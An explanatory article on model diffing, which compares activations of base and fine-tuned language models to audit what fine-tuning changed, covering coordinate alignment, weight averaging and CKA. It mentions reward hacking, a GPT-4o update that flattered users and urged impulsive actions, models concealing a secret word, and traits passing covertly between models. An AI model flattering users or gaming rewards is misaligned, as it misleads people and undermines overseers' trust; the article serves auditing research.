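# When activation differences between fine-tuned models show what fine-tuning changed

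## What subtracting one model's activations from another's assumes

Model diffing is the study of what differs inside two related neural networks, usually one language model before and after fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller body of text chosen to change it, such as conversations in the style of an assistant or medical questions with expert answers. The fine-tuned copy keeps the base model's architecture, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually change little. Researchers can therefore run both models on the same sentence, record the activations, which are the intermediate numbers each model computes, and subtract one set from the other. The differences give information about the fine-tuning only under certain conditions, and the subtraction produces a result whether or not those conditions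 hold.

Much of the interest in the method comes from people who audit models for unwanted behaviour, because many such behaviours enter during fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on neural network internals, gives reward hacking (scoring well on a task's measure without doing the task) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

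Auditors have less to examine if they can limit themselves to what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software, where a programmer approving an update to a million-line program reads the fifty lines that changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that a similar tool might have flagged the GPT-4o problem before release, but this is conjecture, since its experiments covered only four openly available models. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind suggests that comparing a model before and after a safety technique is applied could also show researchers what the technique did.

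The software analogy makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A changed line of code can be read directly, but someone has to interpret a changed activation, which is a list of numbers. Anthropic warns that one comparison can flag thousands of differences, few of them risks. Subtraction also cancels what the two models share. If the base model already flatters its users and the fine-tuned copy does so equally, the subtraction will show little sign of it, so the method suits a modified version of a model that the auditor already trusts.

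Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) write in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that problematic behaviours typically arrive in fine-tuning and so "live in the difference between the two models". This premise of such audits is roughly right, but fine-tuning more often adjusts abilities that a model already has than creates new ones. Google DeepMind describes a comparison of models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The earlier models could already backtrack from a mistake if someone forced them to begin with a word such as "wait", but they were not good at recognising when to do it. A difference between two models may therefore reflect a change in when the model uses an existing behaviour.

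### Activations and the difference δ

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for the model (512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that at layer ℓ

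h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the residual stream at any layer as the token's initial vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. In most work on comparing fine-tuned models, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token.

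Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, define the activation difference for layer ℓ and token j as

δ(ℓ, j) = h_ft(ℓ, j) − h_base(ℓ, j),

where h_ft comes from the fine-tuned model and h_base from the base model. Both models process the same text, so the wording of the text cannot by itself produce a difference. Since the residual stream is a sum, δ at layer 20 collects the effects of changed weights in all the layers before it. A large value there does not place the change in layer 20.

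The size of δ also depends on the text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured it in models fine-tuned to play a guessing game while concealing a secret word. There were twenty fine-tuned models for each of four base models, which had 7 to 70 billion weights. They rescaled all activations to equal length and chose a unit in which 1 is about the typical spread among the base model's activations on unrelated neutral prompts. Across the four base models, the median shift ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts and from 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the game. A measurement of how far fine-tuning moved activations therefore applies only to the model and texts used.

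The contents of δ depend on which two models are compared. In the simplest case, they are a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, and δ includes the effects of all the training between them, intended or not.

A researcher can instead compare sibling fine-tunes, two models that started from the same base model and went through separate training. If the siblings are A and B, then

h_A − h_B = (h_A − h_base) − (h_B − h_base) = δ_A − δ_B.

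Subtracting B's activations from A's cancels the base model's contribution and any change that both trainings produced alike. Without the base model, however, we can't tell whether a component of the difference comes from something A gained or from an opposite change in B.

The remaining comparison spans two stages of training. A chat model is made by fine-tuning a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. If someone fine-tunes the chat model further and an auditor subtracts the raw model's activations, the result is (h_ft − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_raw), the change from the last stage plus the change from all of the chat training. Minder and colleagues ran this comparison on chat models that they had trained to believe false facts, and regard it as the more realistic test because the total change is so much larger. The false facts were still detectable, but the effects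 of a subtler last stage might not be. An auditor who attributes the whole difference to the last stage will also mistake ordinary features of chat models for effects of that stage.

### Identical behaviour with different activations

All these subtractions assume that coordinate 1 of one model corresponds to coordinate 1 of the other. But two models can behave identically without this correspondence. For example, a very small network might have one input x, two neurons and one output. Neuron 1 outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron 2 outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these two values, weighted by outgoing weights of 3 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. Swapping the two neurons together with their outgoing weights gives a second network.

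| Input x | Activation, original | Activation, swapped | Swapped minus original | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | 6 |
| 5 | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (−5, 5) | 15 |
| −2 | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | 2 |

The outputs agree for every input, because the swap only changes the order in which the network adds two numbers. Yet the difference in activations is √2 times as large as the activations themselves. It always equals (−x, x), so an analyst who didn't know about the swap would find a single direction in the difference, with a strength that tracks the input perfectly, and might well wrongly conclude that training had added a detector for x.

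Reordering the neurons in a layer of any size, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits this general result to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. Even ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which introduces tests for whether two models have a common origin, shows that the result also holds for the gated MLPs common in language models.

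Reordering the neurons inside an MLP does not change its output, so it does not change the residual stream. But *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, explains that the residual stream itself can be rotated in any way without changing the model's output, as long as the weights are adjusted to compensate. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that the same rotation must be applied across the initial token vectors, every layer and the final conversion into probabilities.

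Models trained from different random starting weights seem to end up with their activations in different orientations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from its own random starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, on one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations worse than a constant guess at their average would have. McCann then fitted one rotation between the two models from a single batch of activations, which brought the share of variance the SAE reconstructed to within 0.025 of its result on the first copy. The models are tiny and the work is one researcher's, but comparing raw activations clearly failed. Fine-tuned copies of one model are easier to compare because they start from the same weights and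 so from the same coordinates.

Even after perfect alignment, two models' activations can differ in ways that don't affect their outputs. If we add a third neuron to the two-neuron network, with an output of 10x for positive x and an outgoing weight of 0, the activation at x = 2 becomes (2, 0, 20). The new neuron dominates every comparison but contributes nothing to the network's output, and no rotation will remove it. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of behaviour-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling such features. They built networks that computed exactly the same function but had almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their responses to different inputs, and others that computed different functions but had highly correlated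 patterns.

They also prove that, under stated conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest overall size that compute a given function can fix the geometry of the activations. Features then count in proportion to their contribution to the output. The proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, and how closely large language models meet the conditions is an open question.

### Four claims about a difference

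Calling an activation difference meaningful can mean any of four things: that the models share coordinates, that the difference exceeds what any training would have caused, that its content can be traced to the training data, or that it affects behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, almost any chat training changes behaviour a great deal, so a difference can have large effects and still reveal nothing about the particular conversations in the training set.

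Subtracting activations assumes that the two models share coordinates, meaning that a given direction in activation space plays the same role in both. The neuron swap violates this condition. The condition can also hold for most directions and fail for a few. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that methods based on learned directions cannot currently distinguish this rotation from the appearance of a new concept. One way to probe the condition is to move activations from one model into the other and see whether the recipient still works.

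Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whatever the data, so the activation difference δ has to be compared with the difference that ordinary training produces. Suppose a model fine-tuned on medical advice shows a strong δ at the start of every text. If a copy of the same base model, trained by the same recipe on cooking articles, shows the same δ, the medical data do not explain it. Without a control fine-tune like the cooking model, an auditor cannot tell how large a difference to expect from training alone.

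Tracing the difference to the data means showing that its content matches what this model learned from and not what some other model learned from. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a tool that turns an activation difference into a written description, and checked whether the description named the word the model was concealing. They then looked for each word in the descriptions of all the other models. Most words appeared far more often in descriptions of the model that was concealing them, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in descriptions of all the models. Testing the tool only on the model concealing "book" would therefore have looked like a success, even though the tool tends to produce that word whichever model it describes.

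A change in activations may have no effect on behaviour, as with a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0, so researchers have to test the effect by intervening on the model. They usually do this by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing a direction while the model writes. Anthropic found a direction in Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B associated with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying a direction associated with American exceptionalism led to assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Llama direction could therefore change what the model wrote, but the model's ordinary answers did not appear to depend on it.

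## Why copies of one model usually keep the same coordinates

Two fine-tuned copies of a base model start from identical weights, so each neuron in one copy initially matches the same-numbered neuron in the other. Training then changes each copy separately, and nothing in the procedure forces the neurons to keep matching. Researchers have mostly checked indirectly whether the match lasts, by averaging the two copies' weights and seeing whether the resulting model still works.

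### Averaging the weights of two models

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two models with the same architecture, each written as one long list of numbers. Let L(θ) be the loss, a measure of average error on some dataset. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that actually come next. As α goes from 0 to 1, the weighted average αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B moves in a straight line from B's weights to A's. Two models have linear mode connectivity (LMC) if the loss stays about the same along the whole line:

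L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ L(θ_A) ≈ L(θ_B) for every α between 0 and 1.

A "mode" is just a trained model with a low loss. If the loss rises somewhere along the line, researchers speak of a barrier. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, define its height by a formula they take from earlier work:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)) ].

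The subtracted term interpolates between the two models' losses, so a path along which the loss falls steadily from the worse model to the better one has no barrier.

Averaging depends on coordinates because it combines each weight of A with the weight in the same position in B, even if the two weights do different things. When we average the two-neuron network with its swapped twin, the incoming weights cancel to 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The squared error against the original outputs at x = 2, 5 and −2 is 0 for both original networks and about 88 for the averaged network.

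Large networks trained from different random starts usually have barriers between them too. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) write in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that LMC is common when models shared the early part of their training, or when researchers reorder one model's neurons to match the other's. They distinguish LMC from the weaker property of being connected by some low-loss path, which may be curved. Researchers can build curved low-loss paths between independently trained networks, so such a path is poor evidence that two networks share coordinates.

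Work on shared early training goes back to *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020). *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. One network trains briefly and then splits into two copies. The copies finish training on the same task with different random noise, such as the order of the data. If the split comes at a suitable point, the finished copies have LMC.

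Fine-tuned copies of one model share all of its pretraining, which is much more than a short early phase. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned image classifiers on photographs, sketches and chest X-rays. They generally found no barrier between two runs that started from the same pretrained weights. According to *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, the fine-tuned copies also made similar mistakes, had similar features and stayed close together in weight space, while networks trained from random weights showed none of these similarities. Juneja and colleagues add that the networks trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights. Identical starting weights were therefore not enough without pretraining.

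Later authors have sometimes overstated this result. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang reported an observation about certain image classifiers, but Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, restate it as a theorem that all models fine-tuned from one pretrained model remain in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. To get from this supposed theorem to LMC, Yang and colleagues also assume that the basin is roughly convex. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points.

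### The first-order argument

There is a simple reason to expect fine-tuned copies to keep their coordinates. Let h(θ) be the activation that a model with weights θ computes at some layer and token of a fixed text. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, then

h(θ + Δ) ≈ h(θ) + JΔ,

where J is the table of derivatives of each activation coordinate with respect to each weight, taken at the base model. For sibling fine-tunes A and B of the same base model, this gives

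δ_A ≈ JΔ_A, δ_B ≈ JΔ_B and h_A − h_B ≈ J(Δ_A − Δ_B).

The same J appears in all three expressions. Coordinate 1 of A and coordinate 1 of B are both slightly shifted versions of coordinate 1 of the base model, so we can subtract one from the other.

Swapping two neurons is too large a change to fit this description. In the two-neuron network, the swap moves the weights a distance of 4, while the whole list of weights has a length of only about 3.5. Rotations need a different argument because they can be arbitrarily small. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the other weights to compensate doesn't change the loss. The gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that changes the loss fastest, therefore has no component along such a rotation, so plain gradient descent with very small steps has no tendency to make one. Language models are usually trained with optimisers such as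 Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, so some drift remains possible.

The argument depends on fine-tuning changing the weights only a little. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight openly available base models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, to their official instruction-tuned versions. The size of the change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the base weights for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Almost every weight matrix had changed, but the cosine similarity between the old and new weights of each layer was about 0.99 or higher, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

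Wang then checked whether this similarity depends on the order of the neurons. Shuffling the 8,960 neurons of one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B did not change the MLP's output, but it reduced the MLP's similarity to the instruction-tuned version from about 1.000 to 0.002. In three models, shuffling the heads of an attention module (parallel units that each gather information from earlier tokens) reduced the similarity from over 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. A large random rotation of the residual stream would have a comparable effect. Instruction tuning evidently caused no such shuffling or rotation, and I know of no more direct evidence that current language models keep their neurons in place.

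The changes from fine-tuning are not always small. Wang found a relative change of 0.61 between the first Gemma-2B model and its chat version, compared with 0.049 for the corresponding Gemma-2 pair. An auditor can compute this number in minutes, and a large value is a reason to distrust the first-order argument for that pair of models.

### Cross-task linearity

The approximation also makes a prediction about models with averaged weights. If activations respond linearly to small weight changes, then averaging two siblings' weights should average their activations. Zhou and colleagues call this property cross-task linearity (CTL). Two models have it if, at every layer ℓ and for every α between 0 and 1,

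h(ℓ; αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(ℓ; θ_A) + (1 − α)h(ℓ; θ_B).

The left side is the activations of one model with averaged weights, and the right side is the average of the two models' activations. The two sides differ greatly for the swapped two-neuron networks. At x = 2, their activations average to (1, 1), but the network with averaged weights has activations of (0, 0).

Zhou and colleagues tested directions by computing the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation. They compared it with the similarity between A's and B's own activations, because the two sides would match trivially if those activations were nearly identical. To test lengths, they projected the averaged model's activation onto the average of A's and B's activations and divided by the length of that average. This ratio should be 1 if the equation holds. The models were small networks trained on rotated handwritten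 digits, ResNet-18 image classifiers, vision transformers and the text model T5. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, both the cosine similarity and the length ratio were close to 1, and the cosine similarity stayed close to 1 even where A's and B's activations clearly differed.

They also replaced the base model's activations at one layer of a vision transformer with the average of two siblings' activations, without training any layer to translate between them. The base model's remaining layers then performed well on both siblings' tasks. When the activations came from only one sibling, the base model could do only that sibling's task. In another experiment, they subtracted a sibling's δ from the base model's activations. Accuracy on that sibling's task dropped sharply, while accuracy on the pretraining task hardly changed. So in these image models, δ carried information about the task in a form that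 the base model's later layers could use.

CTL became stronger with more pretraining and when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data. The length of fine-tuning and the similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks mattered less. These results fit the idea that the common coordinates come from the base model. The paper leaves large language models to future work.

They also prove a bound for a network with a single output. Expanding the output around the base weights makes the first-order terms on the two sides of the CTL equation cancel, so the gap between the sides is at most

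(α(1 − α)λ / 2) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖², plus higher-order terms,

where λ measures how sharply the output curves as the weights change. At the midpoint the first part is λ/8 times the squared distance between the models. Two siblings half as far apart would have a quarter of the error.

The first-order formula is too crude to be a literal description of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues cite Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), who found that first-order approximations of fine-tuned models performed worse than the models themselves. CTL requires only that activations change roughly in proportion between the models being averaged, and the tests measured this on the real fine-tuned models.

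CTL can hold where LMC fails, because LMC requires the two models to have about the same loss on one dataset. A model fine-tuned to recognise house numbers and a sibling fine-tuned on satellite images will not meet that requirement on either task, but averaging their weights can still produce a model whose activations are close to the average of theirs. If CTL held exactly at the output, there could be no barrier between the two models, because the averaged model's output would be the average of their outputs, and for the usual convex loss functions the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. A large barrier therefore implies that CTL fails at the output, though perhaps not at earlier layers.

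### Copies of BERT that came apart

Juneja and colleagues found such barriers between copies of the language model BERT. They studied three text classification tasks. In the main one, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classification layer added on top.

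The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but had learned different rules. Some relied on shared words and would predict that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the dog was scared by the cat", because both contain the same nouns and verb. Others used sentence structure. The researchers measured the difference with a diagnostic set in which the word-overlap rule gives wrong answers. They then averaged the weights of pairs drawn from the five best and five worst copies on this set.

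Pairs within the best five copies were well connected, as were pairs within the worst five. The loss on ordinary test sentences rose to a clear barrier between a good copy and a bad one. The researchers grouped a larger set of copies by the barriers between them, and these groups predicted performance on the diagnostic set much better than the sharpness of the loss around each copy did. They found similar groups among copies trained to recognise duplicate questions. Further training did not bring the groups together. Copies near a boundary sometimes drifted across it, but those near the centre of a group moved further in.

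These results contradict the general claim that fine-tuned copies always stay in one basin, but they are much weaker evidence against shared coordinates. Juneja and colleagues used a matching procedure to search for the reordering of neurons that best aligns two copies, and it left the neurons in their original order. They allow that it may have missed other reorderings. By this test, the neurons still corresponded and the copies had learned different ways of doing the task. The barriers came from a real difference between the copies, which a comparison of activations should detect.

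Each copy of BERT in the experiment received its own randomly initialised classification layer, whereas a fine-tuned chat model normally inherits its output layer from the base model. Despite this difference, the experiment shows that changing only the seed can produce siblings with different strategies, so an auditor who finds a difference between two siblings cannot assume that their training data caused it.

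*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general rule to explain such cases. The paper calls two models mechanistically similar if both ignore the same changes to the input, such as a change of background in a photograph. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues conjecture that two models with a barrier between them, even after allowing for reordered neurons, must be mechanistically dissimilar. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and otherwise rely on experiments with image classifiers.

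The classifiers in those experiments first learned from images, some or all of which contained a small box whose position indicated the correct label, and were then fine-tuned on images without boxes. Fine-tuning with a large learning rate, which changes the weights more at each step, produced a barrier between the old and new models, and the new model ignored the box. With small or medium learning rates, the models stayed connected and the new one kept using the box, unless every original training image had contained a box, in which case a barrier appeared even at small learning rates. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, one classifier that had seen boxes on 60% of its original training images was right on 76% of images without a box but only 24% of images with a box in a random position. Fine-tuning a model to remove a bad habit may therefore leave the habit in place, and subtracting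 one model's activations from the other's would then largely cancel it.

### Paths between current language models

Wang also measured loss along straight paths between base models and their fine-tuned versions, using a small sample of Wikipedia text. One test averaged the two models' weights in a single layer and left the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged. The other averaged their weights in all layers at once. The table gives the largest rise above the fine-tuned model's loss, in nats. A rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token.

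| Fine-tuned model, compared with its base | Largest rise, one layer averaged | Largest rise, all layers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0016 | 0.0000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.0062 | 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.52 | 7.75 |
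| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.09 | 6.73 |

For the first four models, the loss fell steadily from the fine-tuned end to the base end, by 0.04 to 0.09 nats in total, so there was no barrier. Most comparisons of activations use these kinds of model.

The result for Llama-3.2-1B is harder to interpret. Wang calls it a barrier, but the loss rose from 3.22 nats at the fine-tuned end to 5.91 at the base end, and a path that is highest at its endpoint need not have a barrier by the usual formula. A loss of 5.91 is also far too high for a working base model, since it is equivalent to guessing among about 370 equally likely tokens. Wang describes averaging only the transformer layers, so the base end of the path may have been a hybrid, with the base model's layers and the fine-tuned model's token vectors and output step. If so, the experiment shows that some parts of the two models no longer fit together.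 Averaging the last layer alone raised the loss by 2.76 nats, while averaging layers 3 to 15 caused no trouble.

The maths and coding models also descend from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by continued pretraining, which is further training on a very large body of text. Averaging all of each model's layers with the base model's raised the loss by 6.7 to 7.8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by at least 800. A poor base model cannot explain this, because the same base model had the lower loss of the two ends of the flat path to its instruction-tuned version. So common ancestry does not guarantee LMC when the later training is heavy enough. Even so, across four continued-pretrained Qwen2.5 models, the cosine similarity with the base weights was between 0.52 and 0.75, far above the 0.002 that shuffling produced. Many neurons had probably kept their places even though the path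 between the models was no longer flat.

The study's closing discussion still lists path measurements as future work, which conflicts with its own results and is presumably left over from an earlier draft. The study also measures only paths from a base model to a fine-tuned version. Flat paths from the base model to fine-tuned versions A and B do not guarantee a flat path from A to B, so the results support computing δ more strongly than they support subtracting one fine-tuned version from another.

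Yang and colleagues come closer to the sibling case. They averaged the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-4B in varying proportions. Both versions descend from one base model, but Instruct gives quick answers and Thinking gives long step-by-step ones. The averaged models worked well, and on 50 maths problems their activations at one token moved gradually from Instruct's to Thinking's. Their position along the main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with the mixing weight. This is a weaker result than CTL, since activations can move gradually without being averages of the two original models' activations. Behaviour changed less evenly than activations did. On school maths problems, the average answer grew only from 349 to 383 tokens over the first 30% of the path from Instruct to Thinking, then reached 1,084 tokens at the midpoint.

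Yang and colleagues infer LMC for this pair from a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights. Wang's results show that this inference is unreliable, because Llama-3.2-1B and its base model had about equally similar weights and LMC still failed between them.

Moderate fine-tuning may leave these paths flat partly because large models tolerate most small changes to their weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths, coding and safety stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. Larger models tolerated more noise. But even a tiny step in the most damaging direction the researchers could find destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell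 between these extremes, and the outcome depended on the data.

The flat regions appeared only when Chen and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong. The surface was smooth, with no flat bottom, when they used the probabilities the model assigned instead. Models inside the flat regions often worded their answers differently but still got them right. So a model's activations can change while its test scores stay the same. The study did not examine paths between two fine-tuned models.

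### Traits that pass between siblings

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) provides another kind of evidence. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the filtered sequences. The student also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. This happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Minder and colleagues later used a model that had acquired a preference for cats this way as a test case for reading activation differences.

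Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step that reduces some loss L_T, and the student then takes one small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs. To first order, the student's step cannot increase L_T.

The case of squared error is short enough to give here. The teacher's step is Δ_T = −ε∇L_T, where ∇L_T is the gradient of its loss and ε is a small positive number. The step changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ_T, where J now contains the derivatives of the outputs. The student's gradient step towards those outputs is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, with η another small positive number. Multiplying the two steps together gives

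Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, and it moves partly in that direction whenever the teacher's outputs changed on the inputs used. The proof requires both models to have the same J. If the student had started from different weights, its own derivatives would replace Jᵀ, and the product could be negative.

The theorem covers a single small step, but the trait still passed in experiments that used complete fine-tuning runs. This suggests that a given change in weights continues to have much the same effect in both models well beyond the first step. However, this evidence is about weights and outputs, so it bears only indirectly on the activations in between.

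### What a flat path leaves open

LMC describes loss on a particular dataset. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 in both models can respond to completely different inputs in each, and the loss will still be flat along the path between the models. Lubana and colleagues also point out that the converse of their conjecture does not hold. Models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected, as any two exact solutions of a system of linear equations are.

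A small rotation is the hardest case for subtracting activations, because tests that average weights can miss it. Suppose a network has two linear layers with a two-dimensional activation between them. A second network rotates that activation by 10 degrees, and its second layer undoes the rotation, so both networks compute the same function. Averaging their weights gives a network whose outputs are cos²(5°) ≈ 0.992 times the originals. This error of under 1% would be hard to detect as a barrier. The networks would also pass the CTL tests, because the averaged network's activations are exactly the average of theirs. But the difference between the two networks' activations is 2 sin(5°) ≈ 0.17 times the length of the activations themselves, entirely because of the choice of coordinates.

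Averaging is insensitive to the rotation because its error grows with the square of the angle, while the activation difference grows in proportion to the angle. Feeding the second network's activations directly into the first network's second layer would reveal the rotation much more clearly. If that layer passes its input on unchanged, the output would be wrong by 17%, compared with 0.8% for averaging.

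## What a similarity score such as CKA can and cannot detect

Many studies compare two models' activations using a single number. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing networks trained from different random starts, which do not share coordinates. Researchers now also use it to compare models before and after fine-tuning. In that setting, a score near 1 does not imply that little changed, or that one model's activations can safely be subtracted from the other's.

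### Calculating linear CKA

Run the same n inputs through both models and record the activations at one layer. Put the first model's activations in a table X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and the second model's in a table Y with the rows in the same order. For a language model, each row is usually one token. Then:

1. Subtract from every column its own mean.
2. Compute YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of Y and one coordinate of X.
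3. Take the Frobenius norm of each product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and combine them:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA can be understood more intuitively as the cosine similarity between two lists of dot products, one from each model. Each list contains the dot product of the centred activations for every pair of inputs. CKA is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

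CKA ignores constant shifts, rotation and overall scale. Centring removes any constant vector added to all the activations. Rotating all the activations, or reordering the neurons, leaves every dot product unchanged. Multiplying all the activations by one number changes CKA's numerator and denominator by the same factor. CKA does change when one direction is stretched more than another, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted this. They prove that a score ignoring every invertible linear map cannot tell sets of activations apart when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and the activations are linearly independent.

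### Three changes that CKA misses

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, so that each row of Y is the matching row of X plus v. Centring removes v, so CKA is exactly 1. The activation difference δ equals v at every token, and v may account for the whole effect of the training, since narrow fine-tuning often shifts activations by a nearly constant vector.

If Y is a rotated copy of X, CKA is again 1, however large the rotation. The two-neuron network and the copy with its neurons swapped also score 1. CKA cannot detect the 10-degree rotation that was hard to detect by averaging weights.

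In the third case, X has two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1. Fine-tuning keeps the first and replaces the second with an unrelated feature of the same variance. After division by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while YᵀX has 100 and 0. So

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

The score weights each feature by its squared variance, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. If the smaller feature had encoded whether a request was harmful, the fine-tuned model could have lost that information at this layer without visibly changing the score.

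A high CKA is therefore no evidence that two models share coordinates, and it does not rule out an important change.

### CKA before and after fine-tuning

Studies before 2025 mostly examined BERT and small image classifiers, and generally found the largest changes in the last layers. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) traces this finding for BERT to Merchant and colleagues (2020). In *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, Goerttler and Obermayer (2022) trained small networks on photographs and fine-tuned them on new labels. Early layers hardly changed when the labels were sensible, but changed more as the labels became more random. After fine-tuning on completely random labels, the activations were closer to those of the untrained network than the pretrained one. Early layers also changed least when a network was trained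 from scratch, so stable early layers are weak evidence about any particular fine-tuning run. Goerttler and Obermayer advise always comparing a CKA value with one from another setup.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare the ten best and ten worst of 100 sibling copies of BERT, ranked by the word-overlap test that Juneja and colleagues also used. In early layers, CKA did not depend on whether two copies came from the same group, but in roughly the last quarter of the layers, it was lower for copies from different groups. (The paper's text reverses the direction of this difference, presumably by mistake.) The comparison used only ordinary test sentences, so CKA detected a difference in strategy that the usual accuracy scores did not reveal.

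Measurements on recent language models show a similar pattern, with the largest changes in the last layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares OLMo2-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, before and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports four smaller comparisons, in which the largest changes came in the last tenth of the layers, with scores of about 0.7 to 0.9.

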